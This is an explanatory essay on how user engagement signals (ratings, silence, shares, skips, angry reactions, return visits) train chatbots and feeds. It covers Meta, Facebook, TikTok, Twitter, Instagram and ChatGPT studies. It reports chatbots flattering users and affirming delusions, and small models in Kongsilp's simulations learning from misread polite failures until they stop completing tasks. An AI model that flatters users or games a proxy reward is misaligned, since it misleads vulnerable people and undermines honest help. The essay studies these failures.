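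Developers can reply that they don't need to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They can combine users' reactions with measures of accuracy, safety and honesty, and adjust the weights until flattery no longer increases the reward. OpenAI's account gives this some support, because its primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the April update.

Balancing signals works only if some of them don't share the bias. Suppose thumbs ratings and return visits both equal q + 0.5a, where q is quality and a is agreement with the user. Any average of the two is still q + 0.5a, so adding return visits doesn't help. Averaging one of them equally with a signal that measures only quality gives q + 0.25a, which halves the pull toward agreement. To remove it completely, the developer would have to drop the biased signal or add one that penalises flattery. In practice, return visits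 are a poor way to correct thumbs ratings, because participants in both Hall and Hart's experiment and the one by Cheng and colleagues were keener to return to the agreeable chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues tested a more balanced reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of answers. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the sets grew, which suggests that the model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them.

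This reward model did not show the preference for disempowering replies that appeared in users' raw ratings, which is a point in favour of balancing. But it did not penalise such replies either, so a chatbot that already gives them would keep doing so. The evidence is limited because the prompts were not typical of real use and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

Other signals may also limit the drift without stopping it. The assistant that Meta trained on heart reactions scored lower on helpfulness, even though its training included a separate reward model for helpfulness.

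Developers can also act after training. Lee describes a test by De La Rosa and Madisetti in which eight models held 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusional beliefs. A short instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies affirming the delusions by 73.8%, and having the model also check its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. The test involved no real patients and didn't show whether users would want to keep talking to the corrected chatbot.

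Companies may not want to make such corrections if customers prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that because users prefer sycophancy and it drives engagement, "there has been little incentive for sycophancy to diminish" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, 2026). Schwardmann, however, found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. This may be because companies now watch for sycophancy or because λ is small in most conversations.

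If a company chooses the weights by A/B testing and keeping whichever version users like best, it reintroduces the bias at the last step, however carefully it balanced the training. The company also needs a test that users' approval can't influence. For example, it could give the chatbot two accounts of the same quarrel, identical except for which person is asking, and check whether its verdict on who is right changes.

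## What silence and non-engagement tell a system

Users usually read a reply or scroll past a post without leaving a heart, a thumbs-up or any other reaction. About 99.9% of the replies from Meta's assistant get no heart. A developer who trains on user reactions has to decide how to treat these cases. If they are left out, the system learns only from the people and moments that produce a reaction.

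### What silence can mean

When a user doesn't react, a log of reactions doesn't show why. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a refund for a cancelled train, reads the answer and closes the window. They may have found what they needed, not cared much either way, or given up and phoned the railway. They may also have thought the answer was useless but felt it would be rude or pointless to complain. In a feed, the user may never have seen the item, because the system didn't show it or because they didn't scroll far enough.

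Developers have four main ways to turn this blank into training data.

| Coding of silence | Example | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A no | The heart data of Han and colleagues | Satisfied users rarely react |
| A weak no | Recommenders that give a click more weight than a non-click | The system rarely showed the item |
| A yes, if the user moves on to something else | A labelling guide that Kongsilp used for one version of a model that reads reactions | The user has given up |
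| Nothing | A later version of the same model | Clear reactions are scarce |

Which of these is best depends on how common each kind of silence is and whether some items get more of it than others.

### Counting the missing hearts

Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They had raised the share of hearts to 10%, so their million examples had 100,000 ones and 900,000 zeros.

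Suppose half of the replies without hearts had satisfied the user. Then 450,000 of the zeros, or 45% of the whole dataset, would be wrong as labels of satisfaction. Satisfied users labelled 0 would outnumber those labelled 1 by more than four to one. Raising the share of hearts wouldn't fix this, because half of the zeros would still be wrong.

The zeros are correct as a record of hearts, and Han and colleagues describe hearts only as a practical proxy for satisfaction. Such labels can still rank replies correctly. If half of all users are satisfied and only satisfied users give hearts, satisfied users give them about 0.2% of the time. If that rate were the same for every reply, a reply that satisfied 80% of users would get 16 hearts per 10,000 showings and one that satisfied 40% would get 8. The better reply would rank higher even though 99.8% of satisfied users gave no heart.

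Ranking replies by hearts becomes unreliable when some replies draw hearts more easily than others, as goodbyes did in Meta's data. Suppose a useful answer satisfies 80% of users and a warm farewell satisfies 60%, but satisfied users give the answer a heart 0.1% of the time and the farewell a heart 0.2% of the time. The answer gets 8 hearts per 10,000 showings and the farewell gets 12, so the farewell ranks higher even though it satisfies fewer users. A developer can therefore tolerate a great deal of silence only if satisfied users are about equally likely to stay silent after every kind of reply.

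### Items the user never saw

Researchers on recommender systems have studied uneven silence for longer. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) uses "exposure bias" for the problem that a missing interaction may mean only that the system never showed the item. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a reaction is missing depends on what it would have been. Recommenders routinely produce such data because they choose what to show people by predicting what they will like.

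A film service has 1,000 users. Film A would please 60% of them, but the service shows it to only 100, of whom 60 click. Film B would please 30%, and the service shows it to 800, of whom 240 click. If the service counts everyone who didn't click as a no, including users who never saw the film listed, film A appears to please 6% of users and film B 24%.

Weighted matrix factorisation, a standard method, treats a non-click as a weak negative signal by giving clicks more weight. If each click counts ten times as much as each non-click, the estimates rise to 39% for film A and 76% for film B. Film B stays ahead whatever single weight is used, because it has more clicks.

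A later method, exposure matrix factorisation, estimates the chance that each person saw each item and gives more weight to silence about items they probably saw. If those estimates were right, it would recover the true figures for both films. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, object that it gives the most weight to items the system shows often. A model that has to fit thousands of items at once will then predict the rarely shown ones poorly.

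Their own correction assumes that a person clicks if they saw the item and it was relevant to them. Let Y be 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and let θ be the probability that the system showed them the item. Training then minimises the average of

loss = (Y/θ) × L₁ + (1 − Y/θ) × L₀

where L₁ is the penalty on the model's prediction if the person likes the item, and L₀ is the penalty if they don't. In effect, the formula replaces the label Y with Y/θ. For film A, θ is 0.1, so each click counts as 10 and the 60 clicks stand for 600 of the 1,000 users. For film B, θ is 0.8, so each click counts as 1.25 and the 240 clicks stand for 300 users. The estimates are now 60% and 30%, as they should be.

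Saito and colleagues tested the method on song ratings from Yahoo. The test songs were picked at random for each listener, so the test was free of exposure bias. The method scored 20.4% higher than exposure matrix factorisation at ranking the top five songs. Among the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best rival by 11.8%, though it was worse at choosing the single top song. The dataset didn't include the true probability of exposure, so the researchers estimated it from each song's popularity. This estimate is crude. A song may have many clicks simply because people love it, and the formula would then discount those clicks as a product of exposure.

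The correction is also least reliable for rarely shown items, which need it most. If the service had shown film A to only two people, each click would count as 500, and the estimate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Developers often set a minimum for θ to avoid such swings. With a minimum of 0.05, a click counts as at most 20, so even two clicks out of two would put film A at 4%. The minimum makes the estimate steadier but brings back the bias against rarely shown items.

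The probability also has to be right for each person, not just for each film. Suppose the service had picked the 100 viewers of film A because they love that kind of film, and 90 of them clicked. Using a θ of 0.1 for everyone would give an estimate of 90%, when the true figure is 60%. A platform can avoid some of this guesswork by logging what it shows, but those logs don't show whether the person noticed the item.

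### Replies that everyone saw

Correcting for exposure does little for a chatbot because users nearly always see the reply, but their willingness to react varies. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* uses copying as its example and assumes that users copy a reply only when they are both satisfied and inclined to act. Of the four possible combinations of satisfaction and inclination, the other three produce no copy. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but hardly anyone copies a line of friendly conversation.

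The method trains one estimator for the chance that a reply satisfied the user and another for the chance that the user would act, then uses both to split each silent case among the three groups that produce no signal. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied. If satisfied users copy factual answers 80% of the time, the absence of a copy lowers the chance that the answer satisfied its reader from 60% to 23% (0.12/0.52). If they copy casual conversation only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 57% (0.54/0.94), so silence there is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction.

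The researchers took three datasets with known ratings and simulated users who reacted to only some of the replies they liked. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings a reward model could explain. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a model that treated silence as a negative response explained 15% of the variation, and the new method explained 52%. On the other two datasets, the new method raised the figure from 12% to 31% and from 55% to 79%.

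The advantage was largest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the two methods was about 65 percentage points when 10% of liked replies received a reaction and about 10 points when 90% did. Coding silence as a no is a tolerable shortcut where most satisfied users react, but hearts are far rarer than even the lowest reaction rate tested.

The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the four groups are correct, but reactions alone can't show whether they are. If users copy an answer 10% of the time, it may be that half of them liked it and a fifth of those copied it, or that a fifth liked it and half of those copied it. Both produce the same log, so the method has to use patterns in the text to tell them apart. In these tests, the researchers chose how reactions depended on satisfaction, and real users' reactions may be less regular.

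### Learning from polite failures

Kongsilp's experiments with nightly training tested what happens when a system keeps acting on such readings. They followed 127 simulated "lives" of small language models, most of them in a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. A model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day, a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts the model would train on. Regular tests on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100, starting at about 13.

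The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with up to five lives for each.

| Who judged the attempts | What the judge went by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Clear praise was a yes; silence and moving on were nothing | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own record of the attempt | 27 |
| The model itself, hearing the shopper | Its own record and the shopper's words | 23 |
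| Nobody (no training) | Nothing | 14 |

The self-judging models did well at first. After a week, they averaged 55 without the shopper's words and 45 with them, but all of them then declined. In a longer run, five self-judging models that received the shopper's words peaked at an average of 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5, with three of them at zero, while a model trained on true outcomes was still at 61. Kongsilp tried four designs for the part of the model that stores new lessons, and performance declined within two weeks with all four.

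Some of the gap may come from a difference in how the model was trained. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at tasks it had apparently failed, and successful second tries became extra training data.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small model that was given only the request and the shopper's reaction. Its training stopped before the lives began, so the shopping model could not change how it was judged. The judge had three versions, v1 to v3. V1 did fairly well with shoppers who used one fixed sentence for each outcome, averaging 40 on day 14.

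For v2, Kongsilp made the shoppers more realistic, and some now gave up politely. Two of the five lives reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for size 6.5 loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and v2 gave the attempt full marks with 92% confidence. Training on such attempts taught the models to stop buying. Across the experiments, collapsed models made a purchase in only 4% of test tasks, compared with 19% before any training.

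The first night was so dangerous because an untrained model gave the judge many failures to misclassify. The model failed to buy anything in about 80% of tasks, or 24 of the day's 30, and the simulated shoppers gave up politely in 12 of those. On recorded reactions, v2 misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, which suggests it would accept about two failures on the first night. The three models that collapsed had each learned from one to three such failures. A more capable model would fail less often, so the same judge would do less harm later.

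Across all three versions, seven of the 20 lives learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one had never learned from anything.

A larger judge model may not solve the problem. Kongsilp trained v3 using a 32-billion-parameter model as a teacher, and that model classified about half of the polite complaints as approval, although it had generated them.

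### The price of abstaining

Before scoring a reaction, v3 checks whether it is a clear verdict on the result. If the shopper is silent, vague or sarcastic, or thanks the model only for its effort, v3 gives no score and the shopping model learns nothing from that attempt. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints scored as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. On day 14, four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 for true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

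The four surviving models had too few examples to learn from. They learned from about two attempts a day, while models trained on true outcomes learned from about 20. They used only 10% to 13% of their own good attempts, because shoppers seldom said clearly that they were happy. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes.

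Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. Most models using v1 kept their gains for two weeks, despite learning from at most seven attempts in that time, so scarcity, the obvious explanation, may not be the cause. Training a model on two true successes a day would help show whether it is.

Some of the shortage came from discarding useful evidence. In Kongsilp's design, shoppers moved on without a word only after purchases that were mostly or exactly right, so counting moving on as a yes would have been correct in this shop. Complete silence had the same 20% base rate after every outcome, so v3 was right to ignore it as uninformative. Real people may go quiet more often after a failure, or move on because they have given up. A developer would need to know how often each response follows success and failure before choosing how to code it.

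Abstaining also doesn't help when the user is clear but mistaken. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, 80% of the lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, models with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from customers' reactions fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Models of the same size that learned from true outcomes also got worse, falling to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks. On airline tasks alone, the models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%, and those that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2%.

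All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the shoppers' behaviour. The labelling guide for v3 included an example almost identical to the give-up that v2 had misread, so the shop wasn't an independent test of v3's improvement. The models were tiny, most comparisons used three to five lives, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. A large commercial chatbot that mixes many sources of training data is unlikely to collapse quickly because of two misread thank-yous. But wherever real approvals are scarce and failures are common, even a low error rate can fill much of the training data with failures.

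### Skipping a video

Video apps get some evidence even from people who never press a button, because they record how long each person watches. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how TikTok responds when an account skips videos it used to watch. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones, each assigned an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account watched 25 search results on its topic, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Between 38% and 45% of the feed videos were on the topic, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

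The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. The copies had the same history, so any consistent difference in the videos TikTok showed them next came from how each account was used after the copying. In one test, the researchers compared three ways of responding to cooking videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
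|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

TikTok seems to treat a skip as a weak sign of disinterest. Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos, while the button cut it to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from that of an account with no such history. The button worked even though these accounts had watched the videos first, which TikTok would normally treat as a sign of interest. In 10 of 15 longer runs across all three topics, the button reduced on-topic videos significantly more than skipping did. But users can reach it only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may not know it exists.

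In the final stage, some accounts began watching their old topic again after rejecting it for 200 videos. The researchers counted the topic as having returned if the account saw significantly more of it than one that kept rejecting it. It returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after using the button. For sports betting, it returned in two of five runs after skipping and in one of five after using the button. TikTok may be right to respond this way if a person has changed their mind, but the response is much less welcome for someone who is trying to stop gambling and slips. TikTok can't distinguish the two cases from the viewing record alone.

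The accounts were programs with no preferences of their own, so the experiment shows how TikTok treats a skip but not how often a skip means dislike. The accounts also rejected their topic more persistently than most people would and never took up a new interest. A real user who starts watching something else might push the old topic out of the feed faster.

### Buttons that few people press

TikTok's button is effective, but most people don't use controls like it. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues documented, most platforms reported that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. A 2022 analysis at Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. A developer who took the lack of complaints as consent would conclude that people approve of nearly everything they see.

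Default settings affect what inaction seems to show, because many people evidently keep whatever setting they are given. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If inaction revealed a preference, the first figure would mean that over 99% of people want to see like counts, and the second that more than a third don't. Inaction also depends on how visible the controls are. One platform at the workshop had raised the use of its controls by as much as ten times by making them more prominent.

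Rare complaints can still be very useful. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from light negative feedback, such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post, and added its predictions to the ranking. In surveys, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Facebook could use feedback from the few users who clicked the X to estimate what silent users would have rejected. This is better than counting silence as approval, but it depends on silent users disliking roughly the same things as those who complain. The workshop's participants also warned that people sometimes report or block posts strategically to reduce their reach, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

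Cunningham and colleagues favour surveying users more often about individual items. The platform usually chooses at random whom to ask and about what, so the answers don't come only from people who volunteer feedback. Meta could use such a survey to replace the guess that half of the replies without hearts had satisfied the user. If 1,000 randomly chosen users who gave no heart all answered, and half said the reply had helped, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

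But people can ignore surveys too. If only 100 of the 1,000 answered and 70 of them said yes, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, depending on what the other 900 thought. To narrow that range, Meta would need either more answers or an assumption about why the rest didn't reply.

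## What sharing and dwelling on distressing content tell a system

People share upsetting posts for many reasons, but a platform records the same event each time. A share is therefore ambiguous, even though it is deliberate and seems more informative than silence. Someone might share a video of a flooded road to warn the neighbours, a photograph of a beaten demonstrator to protest against the police, or a dead friend's last message out of grief. A teenager who shares a post about despair may be asking for help. Records of people lingering over posts that hurt them, or talking through a crisis with a chatbot late into the night, are just as ambiguous.

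### What a count of shares leaves out

A person who shares a flood warning wants others to see it. A ranking formula may also treat the share as a sign that she wants to see more posts like it, which is usually true for a recipe but not for a flood warning. Suppose 1,000 people see the warning and 60 share it, while 1,000 see a recipe and 20 share it. Suppose also that 6 of the people who shared the warning want more posts like it, compared with 15 of those who shared the recipe. The warning then has three times as many shares but less than half as many sharers who want similar posts. The platform has good reason to show the warning to more people, but not to show all 60 sharers many more posts about disasters.

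People often explain why they are sharing a post in the text they add to it. Facebook's system for counting "meaningful social interactions", introduced in 2018, rewarded such text regardless of its content. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. A furious objection could therefore count six times as much as a reshare without text.

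BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year. But Facebook's data scientists took up the complaint, and its researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

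More recent evidence suggests that shares are a better guide to people's values than replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X about their values and had a language model identify the values expressed in posts. They then calculated how closely each user's ranking of values matched the values in the posts they engaged with, on a scale from −1 to 1. For reposts, the average match was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, it was −0.07 and 0.06. People seem to repost mostly what they agree with, but they often reply to argue.

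X's ranking algorithm has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Across 715 users, posts from accounts they followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to their own (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to show them more, and they argue again. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only 6.8% of the 961 engagements they recorded from 149 people, or about 65, were replies.

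### Facebook's angry reactions

Facebook had already run into this problem with its emoji reactions, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) report from internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017, the ranking algorithm counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping the like button, so the post must have made a stronger impression. Written replies counted even more, up to 30 times as much as a like.

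The formula measured how strongly people reacted, but not whether they were pleased. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced an early message in which an employee asked whether the formula would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly told a user that people could press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but people who did so were likely to see more of it.

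In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the weight of "angry" that year, but the company decided not to distinguish between emotions and instead reduced the weights in stages. The last column of the table applies these weights to an invented post with 100 likes and 60 angry reactions, competing with a post with 300 likes and nothing else.

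| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" and "sad" | Score of the angry post (rival: 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 340 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 190 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

Facebook also demoted posts it thought were harmful, typically by halving their scores. But the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, while a few scored as much as a billion, so a post with a halved score could still appear at the top of the feed.

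After Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is good evidence that counting angry reactions had not helped Facebook much, even commercially. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the size of the improvement, and some of it may have come from other weights that Facebook changed at around the same time.

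The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" did far more than "angry" to promote posts because people used it 25 to 30 times as often. The totals support this. In a typical week, Facebook recorded 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones, which at five points each come to 55 billion points and about 2 billion points. But a feed ranks individual posts against each other, and the angry reactions were concentrated on a particular kind of post, so they could decide which political posts reached the top even if they made up a tiny share of all points.

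People who wrote posts also adapted to the formula. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Parties have other reasons to attack their opponents, but if the estimate is right, the loop affected the supply of posts as well as their ranking. Even if the company later reduced the weight of anger, it would have a more negative collection of posts to choose from.

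Hagey and Horwitz also report that Facebook boosted posts it expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, which helped limit false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", so the company was judging the correction partly by the measure it was meant to fix.

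Facebook argued in its defence that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that people will exploit any ranking system. Its staff also disagreed about anger. One pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. By setting the weight on "angry" to zero, Facebook stopped using a signal it couldn't interpret, but this didn't help it distinguish such a protest from a smear. It kept a positive weight on "sad", which employees apparently called "sorry", and which people can use to offer condolences.

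### Did Twitter users want the posts that made them angry?

People who react strongly to posts that anger them might still want to see those posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

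The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological timeline differ from one another. A positive number means the ranked timeline scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time, or about 70% for political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

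Ranking also increased sadness and anxiety, both in the tweets and in their readers, and made readers slightly happier, by 0.12. It therefore increased all four emotions the researchers measured. They had expected it to make people happier and less upset, because they thought pleasant feelings would bring users back. One would expect the increase in all four from a system that selects for strong reactions of any kind.

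The last row of the table matters most for interpreting engagement. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so ranking by engagement had some value. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for politics.

The study measured participants' feelings at one point in time, so it can't show whether those feelings lasted. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also didn't record which tweets participants shared or lingered over, so the study shows what the algorithm selected but not which kind of engagement led it to select an angry tweet.

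The researchers then simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Tweets in the new timeline expressed more happiness than those in Twitter's, and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship.

However, most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so hostility toward the reader's own side fell while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. They did this because they judged it good for public debate, not because users had asked for it.

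The simulation also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Civil posts from the other side might have been scarce in such a small pool, but a platform could search for more of them. The results also don't show how much of the sadness and anxiety that disappeared was useful. For example, a person may need to read a tweet about an approaching hurricane even if they don't want to.

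### Bad news gets fewer reactions

A much larger study seems to contradict the idea that negative posts attract engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) analysed 6.08 million Facebook posts published from January 2020 to April 2024 by 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. The researchers trained a language model to classify each post as negative or not, and as political or not.

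An estimated 12.6% of posts were negative. These drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, and negative political posts drew slightly fewer still. The estimate for shares was also lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Negative posts accounted for about 10% to 13% of all engagement, roughly in line with how common they were.

This is strong evidence that negativity alone does not reliably increase engagement with news on Facebook. Its effect varied between outlets in size and even direction, so earlier studies of a single publisher could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The finding also helps correct the impression that most of what people engaged with was rage, which the account of angry reactions could leave.

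But the researchers had no record of how many people saw each post. Suppose Facebook shows a neutral story to 10,000 people and gets 200 reactions, then shows a grim one to 6,800 people and gets 170. The grim story gets 15% fewer reactions, even though a larger share of the people who saw it reacted (2.5%, compared with 2%). Most of the data also come from after September 2020, when angry reactions had stopped counting in Facebook's ranking. In 2021, Facebook began expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. The lower totals may partly reflect those changes.

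Talaga and colleagues argue that if algorithms favoured negative posts, those posts should not get less engagement than others. This is a reasonable argument that Facebook did not strongly promote negative news in those years. But it provides little evidence about the formula used from 2017 to 2020, or about posts by politicians and ordinary users, which the study didn't cover. The researchers also added likes, loves and angry reactions together, so a larger fall in likes could have hidden a rise in angry reactions.

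The two studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked about anger and hostility toward political opponents, while the other study measured negativity. A sober report of an earthquake is negative but attacks nobody. Twitter could therefore have promoted hostile political tweets while Facebook users scrolled past negative headlines.

### Lingering over posts that hurt

Sharing a post is at least a public act. People also stop at upsetting posts because they are shocked, worried or comparing themselves with the person in the picture. They don't mean to communicate anything by pausing, but many feeds treat the pause as interest.

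In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* reported on an internal Meta study of who sees such posts. Meta had surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then examined by hand a sample of what the teenagers had seen over three months, looking for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or concerned disordered eating.

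Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, eating-disorder-adjacent posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. The first group also saw about twice as much material in a wider set of categories that included risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering (27% compared with 13.6%). If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, the first group, 19% of the total, received about 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent material.

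A small difference in attention could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each topic's share of the posts in a feed equals its share of the user's viewing time in the previous round. If a teenager spends one and a half times as long on each body-focused post as on other posts, such posts would grow from 3.3% to 10.3% of her feed in three rounds, without her searching for them or pressing like. The same rule would take them to 66% in ten rounds, far above what Meta found, so something must slow the process in real feeds.

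But the study didn't measure how long the teenagers lingered, and Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation. Unhappy teenagers might search for such posts or follow accounts that publish them. The posts might also make them unhappy, or both might be true. To separate these explanations, Meta could show fewer such posts to a randomly chosen group of teenagers and track how they felt, much as Kalimeris and colleagues lowered the scores of borderline videos on Facebook.

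Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said the study supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025. The company had also recently announced that it would try to keep what minors see in line with PG-13 films.

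Most of the posts broke no rules. Meta had designed its existing screening tools to catch violations, so they missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. Until Meta had a tool that could recognise these posts, its ranking system would have had little information for ranking them lower when a teenager paid attention to them.

### Telling a chatbot about distress

People who tell a chatbot that they feel desperate may write for hours and come back the next night, and both are signs of engagement. Companies have said little publicly about whether they count such conversations as successes.

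The clearest evidence concerns Meta's character chatbot. Meta chose training data partly by predicting whether users would send more messages, and it judged new versions by engagement, so a long conversation would tend to count in the chatbot's favour, whatever it was about. Meta's safety filter may have removed some conversations about crises, but the company published no separate results for emotional conversations.

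In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI describes a different aim and says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a return rate counts people who come back because the chatbot helped them as well as any who come back because they are getting worse and have stopped talking to anyone else.

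There is some evidence that return visits have influenced what OpenAI released. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the sycophantic spring 2025 model, but managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder, the investigation also found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

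These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how often it happens or whether pursuing return visits caused it. The reporting also doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded its models for emotional conversations in particular.

A test of average return rates would barely register the people at risk. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports figures OpenAI released in October 2025, in which 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week, another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Suppose a new version makes one of the 0.15% groups so dependent that its weekly return rate jumps from 60% to 90%. The overall return rate would rise by only 0.045 percentage points. If the same version also pleased everybody else a little,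 the test would show a modest success despite the harm.

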